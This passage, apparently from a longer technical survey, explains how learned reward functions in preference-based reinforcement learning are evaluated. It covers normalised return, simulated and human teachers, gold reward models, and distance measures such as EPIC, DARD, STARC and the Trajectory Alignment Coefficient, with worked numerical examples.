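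Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement under the true reward. The penalty is based on differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action, and it can be weaker if r correlates more strongly with the true reward. However, setting it correctly requires some idea of that correlation, which the return under r doesn't provide.

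A learned reward is usually also a correlated proxy, since a network that fits its training data well tends to correlate with the reward that produced the answers in that data. In a benchmark, the policy is therefore two steps away from what people want, because the learned reward r̂ stands in for r, and r stands in for the intended objective. Normalised return tests only the step from r̂ to r.

### One reward for both the answers and the marks

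Most simulated studies use r both to generate the feedback and to score the result, so they can't show whether r fails to capture the intended objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this set-up as standard.

Suppose that people want a quiet robot but r ignores noise. When the simulated teacher compares two clips of equally fast walking, one quiet and one loud, it does not favour the quiet one. The network therefore learns nothing about noise, and the policy trained on its output may well be loud. Scoring this policy with r does not reveal the problem, because noise does not lower the score. Asking the teacher more questions or using a better network would not reveal it either.

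B-Pref's imperfect teachers don't test whether r matches what people want, because their errors are defined relative to r. The mistake teacher, for example, reverses some answers at random, and with enough answers these reversals tend to average out, leaving a network that agrees with r. People who dislike noise would depart from r in the same direction every time, so their answers would lead to a different reward even if researchers collected more of them.

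Scoring success instead of return makes the evaluation more independent. In their main experiments, Taranovic and colleagues generated the simulated answers from the action probabilities of the best policy they had trained, and measured performance with Meta-World's success test. If the answers had favoured hovering near a door, the policies would have failed to open it and the success rates would have been low. But the test doesn't measure force or smoothness, so it could still miss faults in either.

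### Human answers marked by the environment's reward

Training on people's answers avoids the circularity, but it creates another problem if policies are still scored with r. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward networks on comparisons from 100 crowd workers, then trained policies with IQL and scored them on D4RL's usual scale. Its own design combines four expert networks, with weights that vary from clip to clip. The idea is that people judge by different criteria, so a single network would have to average incompatible answers.

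| Reward network | Average score on six running and hopping tasks |
|---|---|
| Judges each step separately | 60.7 |
| Judges each step separately, filters out suspect answers | 67.3 |
| Judges whole sequences | 77.4 |
| Judges whole sequences with four experts | 84.3 |

A high score means more here than with a simulated teacher, because the crowd workers did not consult r, yet their answers led to behaviour that earned a high return under it. People's wishes and r must have a good deal in common on these tasks, except to the extent that the score comes from the recordings rather than from a useful reward.

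A low score is harder to interpret. The network may have learned the wrong preferences from people's answers, or it may have learned the right ones and people wanted something that r doesn't reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that in one set of Hopper recordings, one expert may have specialised in a stable gait and another in moving forwards, which are partly competing aims. Suppose that r gives the hopper 1 point per step plus its speed in metres per second, and that most people prefer a steady hop at two metres per second to a wobbling one at three. Over 1,000 steps, the steady hopper earns 3,000 points and the wobbling one 4,000, so the gait most people prefer scores lower.

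If the reference policy wobbles, a learned reward that captures people's preference for steadiness gets a normalised return of 0.75, while one that misses that preference and rewards only speed gets 1. The experiments don't show that this happened, but the scores alone couldn't rule it out.

A claim about Walker2D has the same problem. On one set of recordings, the two sequence-based networks led to scores of 107.2 and 108.4, higher than IQL achieved when trained on r. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that such rewards can "encode behavioral understanding" that adds to or exceeds a hand-designed reward. But the scores are calculated from the hand-designed reward. They suggest that the learned rewards were easier to train on, or that the reference run was weak. Someone would have had to watch the robots to find out whether they walked in a way that people liked better.

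Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of crowd workers from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more workers, the score of the single sequence-based network fell sharply, but the score of the version with four experts hardly changed. They attribute the fall to disagreements between the workers. That is plausible, but a larger group could also include more people who disagree with r. With 100 people there may be no single intended objective, and scoring against r then settles their disagreements by a standard none of them agreed to.

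### Asking people to judge the policies

The most direct check is to show people the trained policies without telling them which is which. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated robot that drives across rough ground to a goal. They collected 350 human comparisons of pairs of routes, and for each one the person also ticked reasons for the choice, such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter path. They then trained the robot on the environment's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times a reward learned from this feedback.

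They trained the human reward in four ways: from the choices alone, with the added task of predicting the reasons, with a penalty for large and abruptly changing rewards, and with both additions. Three annotators then compared matched pairs of routes, labelled A and B in random order, and picked the better route or skipped the pair. They couldn't see which policy had produced a route or what reward it had earned.

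| Weight | Human reward learned from | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices, with penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons, with penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Choices, with penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
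| 0.2 | Choices and reasons, with penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

At a weight of 0.2, adding reasons raised the success rate by only 3.3 points, but the annotators' preference rose from 23.1% to 66.6%. The two rewards would seem about equally good from the success rates alone. The average clearance from obstacles rose from 1.78 to 2.01, which may be part of what the annotators noticed. In the last two rows, the success rates differ by 8.4 points while the annotators' preferences are nearly the same.

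Nayak and colleagues don't report how many pairs the annotators saw or which policies they compared. The win rates fit a design in which annotators compared each of the other policies with the one trained only on choices. At a weight of 0.2, the three other policies won 76.1% of the time on average, which would leave 23.9% for the choices-only policy, close to the reported 23.1%. At a weight of 0.1, the same calculation gives 33.0%, and the reported figure is 33.1%. If this is right, the annotators never compared the three better policies with one another, and the small differences between their scores mean little.

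The study also used only three annotators. If they are treated as a sample of people in general, the 95% confidence interval for the 66.6% runs from about 55% to 78%. The interval for the 65.4% runs from about 48% to 83%, so it doesn't exclude an even split. The study is better evidence that human judgement can differ from a success rate than it is for any particular way of learning the reward.

The same kind of test could show whether r is a suitable standard for normalised return. Researchers would show people matched recordings of the policy trained on r̂ and the reference policy trained on r. If the policy trained on r̂ has a normalised return of 0.85 but people prefer it in 70 of 100 pairs, the 15% shortfall probably reflects a fault in r. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. One person could make these comparisons in 25 minutes, at 15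 seconds each, but researchers would need several people to cover differences in taste.

Human judges can also be wrong, because they see only what the recording shows. A robot may look steady from one side while dragging a foot on the other. If the people who supplied the training answers also judge the results from the same camera angle, they may approve of the behaviour they mistakenly encouraged. Using different judges and another camera angle makes this less likely.

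### Gold reward models

Experiments with language models have the same problem when they use a large reward model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues, for example, could measure how far the proxy models' scores diverged from their gold model's scores, but not how far the gold model's scores diverged from people's judgements.

Suppose people prefer longer answers only up to about 300 words, but the gold model scores longer answers higher up to 600 because longer answers were usually better in its training examples. A smaller model trained on the gold model's labels learns the same preference. As training lengthens the answers from 200 words to 600, the gold score keeps rising, but people like the answers less after 300. The normalised return at 600 words could be close to 1, and a researcher who stopped training at the peak gold score would stop much too late.

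Developers fit a gold model to human judgements, so it reflects people's preferences more closely than a line of code that measures forward speed. But in three large studies of language models, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. The gold model has to reduce these conflicting judgements to a single score. Scoring the policies with a second gold model, trained on other people's judgements, would expose some errors, but not those that both models share.

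### What a known reward is good for

A known r is still useful because developers need to try many versions of an algorithm, which would take far too many human answers. Two algorithms, four tasks, six teachers and ten runs of each, as in B-Pref, make 480 training runs. If each run needed 1,000 answers at four seconds each, people would spend more than 500 hours answering questions, and would have to start again after every change to the algorithm. Their answers would also vary between occasions. A simulated teacher costs almost nothing, and another laboratory can use the same one.

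Such an experiment supports the claim that, on a given task and with answers based on r, one algorithm produced policies that earned more under r than another's did. This is narrower than a claim about the quality of a reward, and it can be true even if r is a ridiculous goal. A reward for walking backwards would work just as well for the comparison, and testing an algorithm with several different rewards for the same robot would make the result more convincing.

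The ranking of algorithms is less certain to stay the same when people give the answers. Taranovic and colleagues checked this on two robot-arm tasks, with ten people each answering 50 comparisons per task. The two versions of PAWS came first and second on both tasks, as they had with 50 simulated answers. They led clearly on door opening, with success rates of 86.0% and 82.2% against 76.9% for the next best method, but on button pressing the best three methods were only two points apart.

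Other algorithms may not transfer as well, because the simulated teachers in B-Pref judge a clip by adding up a reward for each step, which suits a network that also judges each step separately. Yuan and colleagues argue that people often respond to the whole sequence. A burst of speed may look good by itself but not if the robot then falls over. This may be why their sequence-based network did much better than the step-by-step one with the crowd workers' answers. A simulated teacher that only adds up step rewards might not have revealed this difference, so researchers choosing between such algorithms need at least some answers from people.

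## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Researchers who know the ground-truth reward r can also compare it directly with the learned reward r̂. This takes no policy training, so a weak algorithm or a short run can't distort the result. The comparison can expose a reward that produces good behaviour only by luck. But most such comparisons still treat r as correct, so they can't reveal its faults.

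Subtracting one reward function from the other at every step doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive number moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, 0.01r and −0.01r have nearly the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

### Removing shaping and scale

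Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore differences that can't change which policy is best. These are multiplication by a positive constant and shaping with a potential. EPIC works on transitions, each of which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It begins by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

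Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and next state are both random, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. These random states and actions are independent, and the researcher chooses their distributions. If R includes shaping by a potential, raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by 1. The formula subtracts m(s), so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

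The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They convert it to the *Pearson distance*:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(r, \hat{r}) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

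Suppose a van can drive between a depot and a customer or wait at either place, and each trip to the customer earns 4 points. The shaped copy of this reward below adds a potential of −10 at the customer. A third reward gives points for waiting at the customer instead of for driving there. There is no discounting, and the four moves have equal weight.

| Move | r | Shaped copy | Waiting reward | r, standardised | Shaped copy, standardised | Waiting reward, standardised |
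|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Depot to customer | 4 | −6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Wait at customer | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

In the shaped copy, the average reward is 5 for moves from the customer, −3 for moves from the depot, and 1 across all four moves. The standardised reward for driving to the customer is therefore −6 + 5 + 3 − 1 = 1.

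A round trip still earns 4 points under the shaped copy, although the copy seems to punish deliveries. Its raw values correlate with r's at −0.70, which gives a distance of 0.92, but its standardised values are identical to r's, so the EPIC distance is 0. The waiting reward has an EPIC distance of 0.85.

A constant reward becomes zero everywhere in standard form, so it doesn't correlate with any other reward. The constant reward that scored 104 on the hopper recordings therefore couldn't pass this test.

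EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the test environment. In a three-by-three grid example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to avoid risking a fall that loses 4.

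### What the regret bound promises

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. Let π\*_r and π\*_r̂ be the best policies under r and r̂. Then

$$J(\pi^*_r) - J(\pi^*_{\hat{r}}) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat{r})$$

where ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. The theorem requires a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states and actions, although a similar result covers continuous tasks under an extra smoothness assumption. The constant K depends on the coverage distribution. At every time step, neither best policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the sample. If one of them makes a transition that is missing from the sample, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

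The bound holds under any dynamics that meet this condition, whereas training a policy tests the learned reward only in the training environment. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret. But the bound is too loose to certify a real learned reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ‖r‖₂ is 1 and γ is 0.99. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is informative only if it is below 100, which requires K times the distance to be below 0.0625. With 100 states, four actions and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 40,000, in which case the distance would have to be below about 0.0000016.

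The theorem also concerns only the best policies under each reward, and a trained walker is rarely one of those.

### The choice of transitions

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the results of training. They used a maze in which an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal, and a second version with the wall moved. They learned four rewards from data generated with r, two of them by the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, and wrote another, called Mirage, to make the measures give misleading results. Mirage equals r except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. They calculated each distance on transitions from random actions, an expert and a mixture of both. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and those closer to zero are better.

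| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to r's values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
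| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the two learned rewards that worked from the two that didn't, even after the wall moved. It is less useful for finer distinctions. The reward fitted to comparisons was about twice as far from r as the one fitted to r's values, but it led to a better return in the second maze.

The adversarial rewards show why a direct comparison can be better than the usual score. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on r. Both rewards would have looked excellent if judged by those policies, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. The EPIC distances revealed the problem without any retraining.

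Mirage shows the main weakness of comparing rewards on sampled transitions. With transitions from random actions, it comes out closer to r than any learned reward does, because random movement rarely reaches the misleading spot. The expert reaches it even less often. Only the mixture of the two gets round the wall and then strays far enough to reach it. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions, but they knew where the fault was. Someone with an unfamiliar reward would have no way to check that the sample covers its faults.

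This effect can be large, as in the example of the van that can take a bridge, a main road or a ford. When the ford makes up 1% of trips, r and r̂ have a correlation of 0.83, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.29. With the same two rewards but equal weight on the three routes, the correlation is −0.50 and the distance is 0.87.

### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC samples the next state independently of the state before it, so it pairs states that no single action could connect. This is deliberate, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a reward network trained on real transitions can give almost any value to an impossible one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

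Their own measure, DARD, samples next states from a model of the environment. It uses this standard form:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\, m_T(s') - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

Here m_T(x) is the average reward for taking a random action in state x, with the next state drawn from the model. The last term averages over random actions A, where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

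Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, and on a task in which the agent has to avoid bouncing balls. One of their rewards equals a shaped copy of r on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. The table gives distances based on random actions and average returns from five repetitions.

| Reward | EPIC, arm | DARD, arm | Return, arm | EPIC, balls | DARD, balls | Return, balls |
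|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 82.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 78.4 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Shaped copy with noise | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Fitted to the shaped copy | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

The noise made no difference to training, but it gave the third reward a large EPIC distance. On the arm, EPIC also puts the last two rewards in the wrong order, while DARD orders them correctly. EPIC places the reward fitted to comparisons slightly closer to r, but policies trained on it earned less than half as much as those trained on the other.

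However, the same DARD distance can mean different things on different tasks. A reward at a distance of 0.064 fails on the arm task, while one at 0.110 gives a higher return than the ground truth on the balls task. On the arm task, the distances of the rewards that succeed and fail differ by only 0.014. A researcher can use DARD to rank rewards on one task, but can't assume that any reward with a distance below 0.1 is safe.

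The balls task also shows that a distance of 0 isn't enough to predict how well training will go. The shaped copy has a distance of 0 under both measures, but policies trained on it earned 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on r, which gives it a normalised return of 1.25. Shaping doesn't affect either measure, but it can change what a real agent learns.

DARD gives better results than EPIC on learned rewards but is less general. It assumes the dynamics will stay about the same after testing and needs an accurate model of them. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable when all the actions in a state earn nearly the same reward, since small errors in r̂ can then outweigh the real differences. They mention robots that act in very short time steps with smooth rewards. *Walker2D*, which takes an action every 0.008 seconds, may well be such a case.

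### A bound from both sides

DARD still uses some impossible transitions. In its last term, S″ follows s′ rather than S′, so the agent may be unable to get from S′ to S″. Skalse and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an environment in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two rewards can agree on every possible transition there and still have a DARD distance above zero. Wulfe and colleagues also didn't prove a regret bound for DARD.

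Skalse and colleagues object to the scale of EPIC's regret bound. The bound grows with ‖r‖₂, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same return. If the best policy earns 1,000 and the worst earns 999, a loss of 0.9 is 90% of what the agent could lose, but it is small compared with a large reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

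STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that use the actual dynamics. One version standardises a reward as

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where S′ is a next state that can really follow from s and a. V^π is the expected return under R of some fixed policy π, such as the random policy, from each state onwards. Subtracting it removes any shaping. The average over next states removes another harmless difference, which EPIC and DARD leave in. Suppose that an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Paying 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same expected value as paying 5 for both, so it can't affect the ranking of policies. The researcher then divides each standardised reward by its size and measures the distance d between the results.

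Let W be the worst-case regret. This is the most that anyone could lose under r by switching from one policy to another that r̂ ranks at least as high, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any STARC distance, there are positive constants L and U such that

$$L\,d(r,\hat{r}) \;\le\; W \;\le\; U\,d(r,\hat{r})$$

The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. It also guarantees that the best policy under r̂ has a normalised return of at least 1 − U·d, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The lower bound means that if the distance is large, some pair of policies would produce a large loss. EPIC has no such lower bound. Any two distances with both bounds can differ only by constant factors, and d is zero exactly when r and r̂ rank all policies in the same order.

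Training can still go well when the worst case is bad, because training might never produce the two policies behind it. The constants also depend on the environment. If U were 10, a distance of 0.05 would guarantee only a score of at least 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Measuring size and distance with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while another choice of this kind cut EPIC's to 0.052. The rewards were random, so the correlations could differ for rewards learned from feedback.

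On larger tasks, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. On the Reacher arm, a shaped copy of r should have a STARC distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of r, which should have a distance of 2. These estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would reject a reward that is equivalent to r. The theoretical guarantees cover only finite environments and exact distances.

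### Comparing rankings instead of values

A simpler measure checks whether r̂ puts recordings of behaviour in the right order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a recording. A person states which of two trajectories is better for a number of pairs, and the computer checks which one has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is

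$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those that are tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is twice the share of agreements minus 1.

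Because people supply the ranking, this measure doesn't require a known r and can also be used to test r itself. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

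The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how much a disagreement matters. In this example, the 0.67 reflects a disagreement about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, but a trivial disagreement over two safe drives could produce the same value.

Like EPIC, the coefficient is unaffected by rescaling. It is also unaffected by shaping, provided that trajectories continue indefinitely and the two trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. But an uninformative reward can still score well on tasks where episodes can end early. With a constant reward of 1 per step, a recording's return is its length. In the hopper-medium recordings, the return under r is almost proportional to length, so this constant reward would rank them in nearly the same order as r.

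Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal that Singh and colleagues introduced. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward did better on the task's own measure. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time from the reward functions alone, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients, which came from a ranking of only 12 trajectories. These results suggest the coefficient can predict which of two rewards will train better policies, at least on a four-by-four grid. But the ranking came from the same measure that later scored the agents, so the study doesn't test whether people's own rankings would work as well.

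In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The researchers computed the coefficient from one team member's comparisons of 148 pairs of clips. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

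They also used a smooth version of the coefficient as a training objective, and the resulting rewards trained policies at least as well as rewards fitted in the usual way on three simulated tasks. A reward trained like this has to be tested on pairs it hasn't seen, since a high coefficient on the training pairs would show only that the fitting worked.

For language models, the closest equivalent is accuracy on pairs of responses. The squeezed reward of Razin and colleagues would have a coefficient of 1, so even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good results from a training run of limited length.

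### Reasons for preferring rankings to policy returns

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the coefficient instead of a normalised return. Their method produces rewards without acting in the environment. Language models propose features that might matter, such as the number of critically ill patients, and a teacher then compares imagined outcomes described by those features. To test a finished reward, they compared its ranking of 500 simulated episodes with the ranking under r.

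The paper gives three reasons for using the coefficient instead of training a policy. Training policies on these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding the best policy is infeasible because the states are continuous and the episodes are long, with 5,760 steps in the insulin task. The coefficient also reflects how r̂ ranks all the episodes, whereas a policy's return depends only on the behaviour that r̂ ranks highest. Finally, the goal was rewards that agree with r, which aren't necessarily easy to train on.

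The arguments about computation are convincing. The argument about ranking all the episodes is weaker, because training optimises for the behaviour that r̂ ranks highest. Suppose that r̂ ranks 500 episodes in the same order as r, and we add one in which the agent exploits a loophole. If r̂ ranks this episode first and r ranks it last, they disagree on 500 of the 125,250 pairs. The coefficient falls only from 1 to 0.992, even though a policy that maximised r̂ would favour the behaviour in this episode.

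A measure called *regret at one* would detect the fault. It is the highest true return in the set minus the true return of the episode that r̂ ranks first. In this example, it equals the gap between the best and worst episodes. It is less stable than the coefficient because it depends on a single episode, but the two are easy to report together.

Neither measure can detect a loophole that no episode in the set exploits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected their 500 episodes while training a policy on r. These episodes range from clumsy to competent behaviour, but they leave out whatever a policy trained on r̂ might discover. Adding episodes from such a policy would help, but it would require the training that the method was meant to avoid.

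In the insulin task, where r prioritises the patient's health, the method reached a coefficient of 0.85 when a language model made the comparisons from a realistic description of the goals. Without ties, 0.85 would mean agreement on about 92% of pairs. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description reached 0.27. These results are strong evidence that the method's reward is closer to r than the directly written one on ordinary episodes, but they don't show how a patient would fare under a policy trained on it.

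### Tasks without a known reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a reference reward to compare r̂ with. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* objects that people use reward learning precisely when nobody can write down the true reward, so EPIC alone is of little use for judging r̂'s accuracy in such cases.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate a learned reward when the true reward is unknown. A benchmark's designers could fit a stand-in reward to a very large set of human answers and use it to judge rewards learned from less data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward r̂ is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then r̂ is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can measure the 0.05 without knowing the true reward. Researchers could also compare rewards learned by different methods and trust the largest group of similar ones. This may help find errors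 peculiar to one method, but rewards learned from the same mistaken answers would also resemble each other.

Another option is to examine r̂ itself. The 2020 work did this with a reward learned in a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affected the output, then tested their guesses on invented scenes. When they removed the goal block, r̂ gave a reward of almost 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. Because the agent covers the block when it reaches it, r̂ had learned to reward the absence of a visible block.

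This error had little effect on behaviour. In a version of the grid with a block in both corners, r̂ gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less for everything else. The correct values are 1 and 0, but reaching a block still earned the most. In both grids, policies trained on r̂ had almost the same true returns as policies trained on r.

The same examination of the Atari game Seaquest showed that r̂ depended mostly on the score shown on the screen. When the researchers hid the score, r̂'s outputs became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still did fairly well. Inspection can therefore show what a reward responds to and suggest which changes to the environment are worth testing, but researchers still have to train a policy to find out how much those changes matter.
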